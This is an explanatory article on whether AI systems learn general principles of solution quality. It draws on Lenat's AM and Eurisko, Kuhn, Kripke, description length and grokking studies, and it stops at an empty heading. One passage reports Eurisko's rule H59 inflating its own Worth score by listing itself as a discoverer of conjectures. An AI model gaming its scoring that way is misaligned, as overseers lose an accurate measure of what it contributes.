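# Whether AI systems develop general principles for judging solutions

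## Facts, rules, heuristics and principles

Many problems have more than one correct answer. A theorem can have both a two-line proof and a twenty-page one, and a programmer can fix a bug in one case or in every case like it. People choose between such answers by general standards, such as simplicity, the best known. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer many problems correctly too. Researchers disagree about whether these systems have acquired general standards for telling better answers from worse ones, or only a large store of facts and shortcuts that often leads to the same choices.

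Some questions can be answered from facts alone, without a standard of this kind. To answer "What is the capital of the country that contains Mount Kilimanjaro?", one needs to know only that the mountain is in Tanzania and that the capital of Tanzania is Dodoma. Dodoma is the only correct answer, so nobody has to judge whether it is better than another correct answer.

Suppose the lights, refrigerator and radio in a kitchen all stop at the same moment. A blown fuse would explain this, and so would three separate breakdowns that happened to coincide. Both explanations fit everything observed, but most people check the fuse box first because a blown fuse requires one assumption and separate breakdowns require three.

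*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat (1983), gives a purer case, in which the solver must supply the next two terms of the series 1, 1, 8, 1, 27, 1, 64, 1, 125, 1. Most solvers notice that every second term is 1 and that the others are the cubes, and answer 216 and 1. But for any two numbers, some polynomial fits the ten given terms followed by those two, so "any answer is legally possible", as Lenat writes. A solver who picks 216 is relying on a measure of simplicity that the series doesn't provide.

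### Four ways to arrive at an answer

*Fact integration* means combining stored facts to reach an answer, without judging which of several valid answers is better. The Kilimanjaro question requires only fact integration.

A *memorised rule* is a stored instruction, or a stored pairing of input and output, that works only on cases like those the system learned it from. A *heuristic* is a shortcut that usually gives the right choice because it relies on a feature that right choices tend to have. An example is "take the shorter explanation". Short explanations tend to assume little, but some, such as "a ghost did it", assume a lot.

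A *principle* is a general standard that applies across different kinds of cases, still holds when easily observed features favor a different choice, and affects which solution is chosen. "Prefer the explanation with fewer independent assumptions" is a principle for a person who applies it to blown fuses, fevers and planetary orbits, regardless of how long each explanation is. *Solution quality* is whatever makes one valid solution better than another, such as simplicity, generality, chance of success or importance. A *surface cue* is an easily observed feature, such as length or a fashionable topic, that correlates with quality but isn't part of it.

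Lenat uses a program for cleaning up chemical spills to show how a rule differs from the reason behind it. The program has separate rules for using lime on sulphuric, acetic and hydrochloric acid. If the lime runs out, the nearest substitute is lye. Replacing lime with lye in all three rules gives good advice for acetic and hydrochloric acid, which only need to be neutralised, but bad advice for sulphuric acid. Lime both neutralises sulphuric acid and forms an insoluble compound that settles out, whereas the compound formed with lye stays dissolved. A program that also stored the reasons for its rules could search for another substance that neutralises the acid and forms a precipitate, even among chemicals that no rule mentions.

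Lenat adds that such reasons are harder to learn than the rules, because experts seldom state them and observation seldom makes them explicit. Learning them becomes worth the effort only as the problems grow in number and variety, so a learner that meets a narrow range of cases may do well without them.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, by the philosopher David Freeborn (2026), treats understanding as a matter of degree. It ranges from merely storing examples to having an internal model that compactly captures how the parts of a subject depend on one another. Following Daniel Dennett, Freeborn counts a pattern as real if a finite description of it compresses the data better than listing them would and supports predictions clearly better than chance. Freeborn thinks present systems often do find real patterns, but hold them as "locally reliable fragments" rather than as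 a few reusable principles. On that view, what any given system has learned is most likely something between a heuristic and a principle.

### Learned systems, and what "emerge" means

Lenat wrote rules into his programs by hand. Most current AI systems learn whatever facts, rules, heuristics or principles they have, and describing how they do this requires a few terms.

A *neural network* is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers *x*, multiplies it by a table of weights *W*, adds an offset *b*, and applies a simple function σ, giving σ(*Wx* + *b*). A common choice for σ replaces every negative number with zero. The numbers a layer produces for an input are its *activations*. *Training* automatically adjusts the weights until the network's outputs on a body of examples come close to the desired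 ones. A *language model* is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word.

Developers then usually train the model further. *Fine-tuning* is additional training on a smaller, chosen dataset. In *reinforcement learning*, the model tries actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward often comes from a *reward model*, a second model trained to score outputs, usually from people's comparisons between pairs of outputs.

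Researchers have two main tools for studying the inside of a network. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict some quantity from the network's activations. An *intervention* changes an activation to test whether the network's behaviour also changes.

Developers don't write standards such as "prefer fewer assumptions" into a network's weights, so if a network has such a standard, it must have emerged. In writing about language models, "emergence" often means a sudden jump in ability as models grow. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite a test of three-digit addition on which a model with 6 billion weights scored 1 per cent, one with 13 billion scored 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion scored 80 per cent. They consider neither the jump nor the surprise enough to establish emergence, and they note that some such jumps become smooth climbs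 under a more continuous measure of success.

Krakauer and colleagues require a new, shorter description of the system that still predicts what it does. Their standard example is a fluid, which can be described by the position and momentum of every molecule or by bulk properties such as pressure and mass. The bulk properties "screen off" the molecular detail, meaning that once an engineer knows them, tracking individual molecules doesn't improve the prediction. Physicists use the term coarse-graining for this move from molecules to bulk properties.

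A standard of quality counts as an emergent principle in a system if it meets two conditions. First, the designers did not write it in. Second, one coarse quantity, such as the number of independent assumptions, summarises many detailed choices that one would otherwise have to list or trace weight by weight.

The first condition is the harder one to define. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish emergence in physics, where simple parts produce complex behaviour, from emergence in organisms, economies and language models, which take in large amounts of structure from a complex environment. They call the first kind "knowledge-out" and the second "knowledge-in". In their view, a property that extensive training has in effect programmed into a system should hardly be called emergent. A model that prefers short proofs because its developers rewarded them is a clear example. A less clear case is a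 model that nobody rewarded for simplicity but whose training text supplied the standard, because it contained centuries of scientists praising simplicity. Krakauer and colleagues hold that the more of the world is already present in language, the weaker claims of emergence become. The claim that a principle emerged is therefore strongest for a system whose training contained neither a reward for the standard nor any statement of it.

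### Four tests

The definition of a principle suggests four tests. They are working criteria, not an established standard of the field.

One way to test whether an AI system has learned a general principle is to give it cases unlike those it learned from. A system that has learned to choose between explanations of electrical faults could be given explanations of a patient's symptoms or of pottery in a grave, where memorised rules about fuses would not help. Krakauer and colleagues mention an example of such transfer in human science, the inverse square law, which physicists have carried by analogy from gravity to electrostatics and acoustics. The test has two weaknesses. A surface cue such as wordiness can transfer as well as a principle can, since wordy explanations tend to assume more in archaeology just as they do in electronics. Testers also typically don't know what a language model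 was trained on, so they cannot be sure that a case is new to it.

*Holding in conflict cases.* A conflict case is a test item on which the surface cue and the principle lead to different choices. Suppose a tester collects 100 pairs of explanations, each with one simpler than the other. In 90 pairs the simpler explanation is also shorter. In the other 10 it is longer, perhaps because it spells out a step that the other explanation leaves vague. Four imaginary choosers would score as follows, with averages given where chance plays a part.

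| How the chooser decides | Right on the 90 agreeing pairs | Right on the 10 conflict pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the shorter | 90 | 0 | 90% |
| Takes the simpler, with a random slip one time in ten | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Uses length half the time and simplicity half the time | 90 | 5 | 95% |
| Tosses a coin | 45 | 5 | 50% |

The chooser that uses only length and the chooser that applies the principle with occasional slips have the same overall score, but on the conflict pairs the first scores 0 per cent and the second 90. The half-and-half chooser scores higher overall than the principled one, because choosing by length is always right on the agreeing pairs. It gets 5 out of 10 on the conflict pairs, the same as would be expected from guessing, so a tester needs both columns to tell it apart from a guesser.

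A good score on conflict cases rules out only the cue the tester thought of. If the simpler explanations in those 10 pairs also use more familiar words, a system that picks the more familiar wording will get all 10 right.

If a system ranks explanations by how much they assume, the number of assumptions in each should predict its choices across thousands of pairs from different subjects. A system that uses separate shortcuts needs a separate description for each kind of case, so the full description of its choices is longer. Description length, the number of bits in the shortest adequate description, is one way to measure this difference. Krakauer and colleagues discuss OthelloGPT, a network that is hard to classify in this way. It learned only from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, and researchers found what looked like a compact internal picture of the board. A later study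 described the same internals as a large "bag of heuristics".

*Control over behaviour.* A network can represent a quantity without using it, and a probe detects only that the quantity is represented. To show that it controls behaviour, researchers have to raise or lower it and see whether the network's choices shift as the principle predicts. Krakauer and colleagues judged the evidence weak that OthelloGPT's internal board produced its legal moves. What a system says also has to be tested against its choices. If it recites the case for simplicity and then picks the more complicated option, it has the principle only as a stored fact.

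### Following a rule and conforming to one

A child doing addition follows the rule for carrying the one, while a falling stone only conforms to an equation. Philosophers have argued for decades about what this difference is. Reiland, in *Rule-Following II*, describes rule-following as a family of cases in which people seem both guided and "normatively" constrained by something general. It guides them in that it helps produce the action, and constrains them in that it also determines whether the action was correct. Someone following a rule can therefore make a mistake by that rule, which is impossible for a falling stone.

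The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) traces the modern debate to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* and its most discussed commentary, Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Wittgenstein's problem was that any course of action can be made to fit some rule. A philosophy handout, *Meaning and Rule-Following*, illustrates this with the series 2, 4, 6, 8, which has no single correct continuation.

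Kripke made the point more precisely with addition. Let "quus" be an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If a person has only ever added numbers below 57, her whole record fits both plus and quus, as PhilPapers' *Kripkenstein on Meaning* explains. The problem is to say what makes it true that she meant plus, so that 68 and 57 should now give her 125 and not 5. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*, the sceptic in Kripke's book argues that no fact about a speaker's behaviour, mind or social life fixes what she means by her words.

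The sceptical argument is about people, and if it succeeds it applies to everyone, so it gives no special reason to doubt machines. But its more modest premise, that a finite record of choices always fits more than one standard, matters a good deal for them. A network that has seen only sums below 57 is in the same position as Kripke's speaker. To distinguish the candidate standards, a tester needs items on which they disagree, such as conflict cases, rather than more items of the same sort. Even then, there will always be another pair of standards that the tester has not yet distinguished.

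The four tests cover only guidance in a thin, mechanical sense, meaning that some general quantity inside the system helps to produce the choice. They do not address whether a rule can constrain a network in the full sense, so that the network gets something wrong by its own standards.

### Standards that guide without dictating

The best-studied principles of quality come from science. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn lists five criteria scientists use to judge a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. A theory is accurate if its consequences agree with observation, and consistent if it agrees with itself and with other accepted theories. It has scope if its consequences extend beyond the facts that prompted it. It is simple if it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise be isolated,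 and fruitful if it reveals new phenomena or unnoticed relations among known ones. Kuhn calls these criteria, with others like them, "the shared basis for theory choice".

He also holds that these criteria work as values, not rules, because they guide the choice between theories without determining it. Two scientists can both value simplicity but mean different things by it. Copernicus's astronomy was no easier to calculate with than Ptolemy's, but it explained the planets' apparent backward loops with fewer devices, so scientists could disagree about whether it was simpler. The criteria can also conflict, as when the more accurate theory covers a narrower range of phenomena.

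*Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects to the word "values" because it makes the criteria sound freely chosen, as though two people could hold opposite ones and neither be mistaken. Samir Okasha raised a more technical challenge, which *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* sets out and answers. He applied a theorem about voting by the economist Kenneth Arrow, treating each criterion as a voter that ranks the rival theories. If accuracy ranks three theories A, B, C, simplicity ranks them B, C, A, and scope ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three criteria rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A, so majority voting produces no winner. Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings avoids all such problems while meeting a few reasonable-looking conditions. Okasha concluded that the criteria cannot determine the choice at all, which is a stronger claim than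 Kuhn's.

When an AI system and a panel of experts disagree about which theory is better, the system may lack a principle the experts use, or it may hold the same principles and weigh them differently, as the experts themselves do. Pairs of theories that differ on only one criterion make it easier to distinguish these explanations.

### Standards written in by hand: AM and Eurisko

AI programs with general standards of quality existed long before modern language models. Lenat (1976) describes AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics in search of interesting concepts. It began with 115 simple concepts about sets and 242 rules of thumb that Lenat had supplied. (He called all of the rules "heuristics", in a wider sense than the one above; several would count as principles.) AM kept a list of possible tasks, each with reasons in its favour and a numerical priority. It repeatedly carried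 out the top task and added any new tasks the result suggested. Its only aim was to keep its activities as interesting as possible, with no particular theorem to reach.

For example, AM tested randomly chosen sets for equality and found almost no equal pairs. It had a rule that if a test rarely succeeds, it should define a more general one. AM's method for testing equality removed matching elements from the two sets, one at a time, until both were empty. The program dropped the requirement that the elements match, which left a test of whether two sets have the same number of elements. From there it reached the natural numbers, multiplication, primes, and the conjecture that every number has a unique factorisation into primes.

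Some of the rules were for judging results rather than generating them. One rated a class as more interesting if exactly one of its members had an interesting property. This rule raised the rating of factorisation, because exactly one of the ways of factorising a number consists entirely of primes. Years later the same rule drew attention to a design for a microchip component in which exactly one of two channels is always open. The rule therefore transferred between quite unlike cases, and its control over behaviour was visible in the code. But it did not emerge in AM, since Lenat remarks in a footnote that AM counted a reason as good if, and only if, one of the supplied rules had marked it so.

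AM's performance declined as it moved away from its starting concepts. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attribute this to its inability to find new rules for the fields it opened up. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, stored each rule as an entry that other rules could inspect and alter, with a "Worth" score between 0 and 1000. In *EURISKO*, Lenat reports that fleets of imaginary warships designed by the program won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and again, under changed regulations, in 1982. Unlike AM, Eurisko had some rules that no person wrote, but these were revisions of human-written rules, and Lenat also wrote the procedure that scored them.

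A flaw in Eurisko's scoring amounts to a natural conflict case. A rule's Worth was supposed to track its usefulness. H59, a rule that Eurisko had made, quickly rose to almost the highest possible Worth. Lenat's team found that whenever the program recorded a promising new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Its Worth no longer reflected its usefulness, but the program still judged it by Worth. The team eventually had to put part of the code where the rules could not change it.

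Lenat also came to think that AM's standards had received too much credit. AM made small changes to short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp, and Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to the code for one useful concept often yields the code for another. He wrote that this made AM's success look "much more like a fluke". Once the code defining a concept had grown from two lines to half a page, the changes seldom produced anything of value, so AM had few good results left to pick out with its rules for judging interest.

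No one has since managed to write the standard down. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe a project in which more than a hundred research group leaders in Germany's Max Planck Society helped to rate how interesting they found AI-generated research ideas. Even with over 4,000 rated ideas, Krenn and Champion still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting. Lenat's method requires someone to state the standard first, whereas a system can be trained from examples alone, although training doesn't show what the system has learned from them.

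## Why training might or might not produce principles

The main theoretical reason to expect general rules in a trained network is that a rule takes up less space than the examples it covers. The minimum description length (MDL) principle makes this precise by treating learning as data compression. In the version given in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, the best hypothesis *H* for some data *D* is the one that minimises

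*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D*|*H*).

*L*(*H*) is the length in bits of a description of the hypothesis, and *L*(*D*|*H*) is the length in bits of the data when encoded using the hypothesis.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, explain the sum as the total length of two messages. Alice and Bob have the same list of questions, and Alice has to send Bob the answers. She first sends a hypothesis, then whatever else Bob needs to work out the right answers from it. The first message is longer when the hypothesis is complicated, and the second is longer when the hypothesis fits the answers badly.

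### A worked example

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours. You add two numbers between 0 and 112 and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8, bits to store, so a table of all the answers takes about 87,000 bits.

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the answers to some modular addition problems, and a 1,000-bit program would let him compute them all. If there are only 100 answers, listing them is shorter, at about 680 bits. From 147 answers on, the program is shorter than the list.

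A heuristic can be the best choice in between. A program that just adds the two numbers is right for 6,441 of the 12,769 sums, and Bob can tell which ones, because a result is wrong exactly when it is above 112. If Alice uses this program, she has to list only the answers it gets wrong. Assuming the program takes 300 bits, the average totals in bits for randomly chosen sums are as follows.

| Answers to send | List them all | Plain addition, listing the rest | Full rule |
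|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 341 | 469 | 1,000 |
| 150 | 1,023 | 807 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 3,410 | 1,990 | 1,000 |
| 12,769 | 87,087 | 43,458 | 1,000 |

The heuristic gives the shortest total for 88 to 207 answers, and the full rule does for 208 or more. The program lengths are assumptions, but the order is typical. Memorising works best for a few cases, a heuristic for more, and the full rule for many. Lenat made the same point informally when he remarked that reasons are worth learning only when problems are numerous and varied.

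A rule for modular addition is not a standard of quality, because each sum has only one correct answer, but the same calculation applies to choices between valid solutions. Suppose the data record which of two explanations an expert preferred, using one bit per choice, and the expert always preferred the one with fewer assumptions. A program that counts assumptions might take 1,000 bits and predict every choice, while a program that picks the shorter explanation might take 20 bits and predict 90 per cent of them. Correcting the second program's mistakes takes another −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits per choice, so the principle of fewer assumptions compresses the data better after about 2,100 choices. If picking the shorter explanation were right 99 per cent of the time, that would take about 12,000 choices. The less often the two rules disagree in the training data, the more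 choices it takes for the principle to become the better compression.

All these numbers depend on the programming language. The theoretical ideal is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Changing the language changes this length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the object, so the choice matters little for very large datasets but can matter a lot for small ones. No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and it is also unclear how to translate a neural network's weights into a program length.

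### What gradient descent minimises

Most networks learn by *gradient descent*. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would change the network's error, or *loss*, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For a language model, the usual loss is equivalent to *L*(*D*|*H*), the number of bits needed to encode the training text with the model's help. This loss doesn't include *L*(*H*), the length of the hypothesis.

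Developers often add a penalty for large weights, but small weights aren't necessarily simple. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, compare 0.1 with 0.02234. The second number is smaller, but as a fraction it is 1,117/50,000, which takes far more bits to write than 1/10. In principle, a single small weight with enough decimal places could encode the text of a book.

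Abudy and colleagues started with networks that already solved their tasks perfectly. Each task was to predict the next symbol in a small artificial language, such as strings of *a*s followed by an equal number of *b*s, or correctly matched brackets. They trained three of these networks further by gradient descent, with either no penalty or one of the two usual penalties on weight size. Every network moved away from the perfect solution under all three training methods. For the *a*-and-*b* language, the approximate description length of the weights rose from 274 bits to more than 5,500. Performance fell only slightly, with losses on test strings between 0.1 and 5 per cent above the best possible value.

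Abudy and colleagues couldn't use gradient descent to minimise *L*(*H*) + *L*(*D*|*H*), because description length changes in jumps and has no smooth slope to follow. They used a genetic algorithm instead, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those with better scores. When the score was the full sum, the search ended within about 2 per cent of the best possible test loss on all six tasks. With no penalty and only a cap on size, the gap reached 39 per cent on a miniature version of English. The MDL search compressed too far on that task, cutting the network from 870 bits to 414 and producing one that gave zero probability to at least one correct continuation. The networks were tiny, so the experiment shows that the objective can matter, but not how much it matters for a large language model.

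The right objective doesn't guarantee that training will find the right solution. Shaw and colleagues designed a smooth objective that approximates description length for the Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. On one algorithmic task, this objective favoured a simple solution they had built by hand, which generalised well, but standard training methods starting from random weights failed to find it.

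Another argument is that gradient descent favours simple solutions even though nothing in the loss rewards them. For example, a network with 1,000 weights might follow a rule whenever 100 particular weights fall in the right tenth of their range, but memorise a table only when 900 do. A random setting of the weights would meet the first condition with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the second with probability 10⁻⁹⁰⁰. Training starts from a random point, so it would be much more likely to come across the rule. The argument works only if solutions with shorter descriptions occupy more of the space of possible weights, which researchers still dispute. Abudy and colleagues suggest instead that gradient descent succeeds because it never fully minimises the loss and so stops short of memorising everything.

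Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, measure compression without describing the network's weights. Alice sends Bob the answers in batches, encoding each batch with a network trained only on the earlier ones. Bob can repeat the training, so he ends up with both the answers and the network. The *regret* is the total number of bits Alice sends minus the number needed to encode the same answers with the final network. In modular addition, a network that learned the rule after 500 answers would have a regret of about 3,400 bits, since the later answers would take almost no bits to send. A network that only memorised would need 6.8 bits for every new answer, up to 87,000 bits in all.

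On two standard collections of small labelled photographs, Yang and colleagues found that regret correlated above 0.9 with the gap between performance on training images and on new ones. Networks that compress better therefore tend to generalise better, at least on these images. But a photograph classifier can compress by using reliable shortcuts, so low regret isn't evidence of a principle. Yang and colleagues also say it is debated whether reasoning from simplicity holds for networks with more weights than they need. Simon, Kunin and colleagues write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that the field still has no unified framework that explains why or how trained networks learn what they do. They point out that researchers can record every weight at every step, so the obstacle is the complexity of the process, not a lack of access to it.

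### Value inside a good policy

Reinforcement learning provides a separate reason to expect something like a standard inside a trained system. A system that reliably takes good actions must somehow separate them from bad ones, and in one idealised case the connection is exact. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, write it as

log π(*a*|*s*) = (*Q*(*s*,*a*) − *V*(*s*)) / τ.

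Here the state *s* is the situation in which the system has to act, and *a* is an action. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next word or fragment. The *policy* π gives the probability π(*a*|*s*) of taking *a* in *s*. *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the value of the action, which is the expected future reward from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. *V*(*s*) is the value of the state before any action. The *temperature* τ is a positive number that sets how random the policy is. The formula holds for a "soft-optimal" policy, which maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, and both *Q* and *V* include that bonus.

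A soft-optimal policy takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(*Q*(*s*,*a*)/τ). Dividing by the sum of these terms over all actions, *Z*(*s*), makes the probabilities add up to 1. The value of the state, *V*(*s*), equals τ log *Z*(*s*), so taking the logarithm of the action's probability gives the formula.

Suppose two actions have values of 0.9 and 0.6, and the temperature is 0.1. *V*(*s*) is then about 0.905, and the policy takes the better action about 95 per cent of the time. Anyone who knew the temperature and these probabilities could calculate the difference of 0.3 between the two values, but not the values themselves, because 0.5 and 0.2 would produce the same probabilities. The policy therefore contains information about which action is better and by how much, but not about how good the situation is overall.

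Xu and colleagues present the formula as motivation for looking for value information inside language models, not as proof that it is there. A language model learns most of its probabilities by predicting human text, so it may give a phrase a high probability because people write it often, regardless of the reward. Xu and colleagues also look for the chance that a particular model will reach a correct answer from its current position, whereas the *V* in the formula concerns an optimal policy. The formula also only relates numbers to one another, so an enormous memorised table of action probabilities could satisfy it without containing any general standard.

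Even a perfect estimate of value would reflect only the qualities that training rewards. If training rewards only correctness, a correct two-line proof and a correct twenty-page proof have the same value.

### General-purpose search

Some AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue intended goals, expect training to produce more than subject-specific rules. They think it favours *general-purpose search*, a process that can take a wide range of problems and return a plan for solving each one. Such a process would have to judge how likely a plan is to achieve whatever goal it was given, so it would contain a reusable standard for at least one kind of solution quality.

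General-purpose search can use *problem relaxation* instead of trying out complete plans one by one. This means ignoring most of the constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using its solution as a guide to the full one. A person planning a trip to the shops, for example, first looks for a free hour, then picks a shop near wherever they will be, and works out the route later. In a maze, ignoring the walls leaves a straight line to the exit, and the length of that line is a heuristic for deciding which corridor to explore first. Relaxation is a general way of generating heuristics, so a system that had learned it wouldn't need to store a separate set for every task.

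Training might favour general-purpose search partly because it is compact. A system that faces many different problems can do well with many specialised parts or a few general ones, but the general ones take less space. A search procedure can also call itself to solve part of a problem. To plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first look for one from Los Angeles to San Francisco, so a single procedure that accepts any start and end point can do both jobs. Search might also help because real environments keep presenting situations for which the system has no stored answer.

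Critics reply that current training doesn't reward compactness enough to produce general principles. A short program can take a lot of computation to run. One of the shortest ways to sort a list is to shuffle it at random until it is in order, which for ten items takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average. A network has a fixed number of layers and weights, and gradient descent looks for the weights that give the best results within those limits. Training doesn't reward leaving weights unused, and searching for a solution takes up computation steps that a good set of shortcuts could use better. Human evolution differed because everything it passed on had to fit into a genome.

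The objection is weaker where shortcuts don't work, as in a maze that changes every time, and for a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Such a model runs through the same weights again for each new word, so it can apply one learned procedure many times. How much search a system learns therefore probably depends on its tasks and on how much computation it can use per problem.

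### A large collection of heuristics

The opposing view is that a trained network is a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of small learned functions with no general standard behind them. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, defends a strong version of this view. It uses "heuristic" more broadly than the definition above, to mean any simple function a person could understand, including logical operations, arithmetic and lookups. One such function might respond to the name Michael Jordan by adding "professional basketball player" to the information that later layers receive. Another might combine signs of a dog's ears and snout into stronger evidence of a dog.

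In this strong version, networks generalise when they combine learned heuristics in ways that didn't occur in training. If 100 heuristics can be combined in any order, with repeats allowed, there are a million possible chains of three. A system could therefore handle many cases unlike its training examples without having a principle that covers them all. If so, success on new kinds of cases is weaker evidence for a principle than it appears, since those cases may break down into familiar parts.

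The essay concedes that some versions of the hypothesis are unfalsifiable, because an unlimited bag of heuristics can imitate anything, including search. It proposes a narrower, testable claim that researchers can break a network's computation down into heuristics that people understand, perhaps a thousand to a million for each pass through the network. It also warns that simple heuristics are easier to find than complex structures, so the evidence will be biased towards them. This bias may apply to the heuristics that researchers have found behind language models' arithmetic.

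The two views differ on whether a model's judgements about different subjects depend on one shared quantity. Finding simple parts in the network can't settle this, because every network consists of simple parts. Suppose a model chooses well between explanations in electronics, medicine and archaeology. If it relies on a single internal count of assumptions, disrupting that count should worsen its choices in all three fields. If it relies on separate heuristics, disrupting one of them should mostly affect its choices in one field. To rule out a surface cue shared across the fields, the tester would still need cases where the cue and the count favour different explanations.

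The description-length test also distinguishes better between a principled system and a collection of separate heuristics as the tester adds subjects, because the length of the description should level off for the former and keep growing for the latter. Heuristics that combine freely might fall somewhere in between, so the difference is a matter of degree.

Errors can also help to decide between the views. Abudy and colleagues distinguish an approximation that follows a rule with some noise from one that gets the rule wrong. People who know how to add make mistakes when adding long numbers in their heads, but most of these disappear when they have a pencil and enough time. If extra computation removes a system's errors in the same way, the system probably had the rule and applied it badly. Errors that remain suggest that it lacked the rule. Researchers can check this most easily in small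 networks trained on problems with a known rule, such as modular addition or the motion of planets.

### Whether there is a system to compress

Compression works only if the data have some structure. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that there is a "relatively simple web of truth" in the world. If truths support one another, a model can fill gaps in its training data and correct errors in it. Queloz borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in which a noughts-and-crosses grid has a single cross, in the left-hand square of the middle row. Someone who knows that the cross isn't in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row can work out that it isn't in the right-hand column, without having to store that fact separately.

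Queloz doubts that truths about value form a web of this kind. He draws on value pluralism, the view that there are many distinct values, which often conflict, and that no common unit or fixed ranking settles the conflicts. For example, telling a friend the truth may be unkind, and honesty and kindness both still matter whichever one chooses. Two contradictory beliefs about geography can't both be true, but under pluralism two values can conflict without either being mistaken, so a model can't use the conflict to correct its training data.

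Other philosophers reject pluralism. Utilitarians, for instance, measure all values by one standard, such as the satisfaction of preferences. If they are right, there is a compact system to learn. Pluralism doesn't make choices arbitrary, though. Queloz stresses that people can have good reasons to put one value first, but these reasons depend on the situation and don't add up to a general formula.

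How strongly this doubt applies to judging solutions depends on the quality being judged. Whether a plan is likely to succeed depends on facts, so a system's estimates can draw on what else it has learned about the world. A short description might capture simplicity or scope separately. The trade-off between them may have no short description, which would fit Kuhn's observation that scientists who share the same criteria still choose differently. Importance and interest look hardest to capture. Krenn and Champion may have failed to find a compact standard for them because none exists, although the standard might also just be complicated.

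A model may find regularities in how people judge even if their values don't form a system. For example, one group of experts may consistently put accuracy before simplicity, and a network that learned this would predict their choices well. But its predictions could fail for experts who weigh the same criteria differently, because it would have learned the first group's habits.

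## Small networks trained on a known law

Researchers who test a language model for a rule rarely know what its training text contained, and often don't know the right rule. In a small experiment they can know both, because they choose a law, such as modular addition or gravity, and generate every training example from it. They then train a network small enough to analyze in detail. If the network has learned the law, it should answer correctly on examples left out of training, and its internal calculations should match some way of computing the law.

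### Grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained a transformer with roughly 400,000 weights on tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. The network saw some entries of a table and had to fill in the rest. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

Trained on half of the division table, the network was almost perfect on those entries within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly rose above chance until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues called this late improvement "grokking". It typically occurred when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise at all. With larger training sets, accuracy on the training entries and the remaining entries rose more or less together.

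The network failed to generalise on some tables. For *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, it only memorised its training examples, even when these made up 95 per cent of the table. As in Shaw and colleagues' experiment, training did not produce a short rule.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It memorised these early and generalised after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Listing the roughly 3,830 training answers takes about 26,000 bits, compared with the 1,000 bits assumed in the discussion of description length for a program that computes them. The network therefore took longer to learn the more compressed solution.

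The rule it eventually learned treats addition as rotation. The network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock. To add *a* and *b*, it turns by the angle for *a* and then by the angle for *b*. A full turn leads back to the start, which has the same effect as subtracting 113. The network represents *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the whole number *k* is called the frequency. It combines the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry, such as

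cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

It then gives each candidate answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

With *k* = 1, an answer off by one would score 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer. The network avoids this by adding the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

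Nanda and colleagues checked this account with interventions. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output raised its loss significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent. These results show that the network uses the rotation to produce its answers, which is what the test of control over behaviour requires.

They also repeated these interventions on copies of the network saved during training. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training examples and did not use the five frequencies. From then until about epoch 9,400, removing the frequencies made its answers on the training examples increasingly worse, although its ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss dropped only after that, as the network lost its memorised answers. Someone who looked only at test accuracy at epoch 9,000 would have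 concluded that the network had just memorised answers, when it had already built most of the rule.

### Why the rule replaced the table

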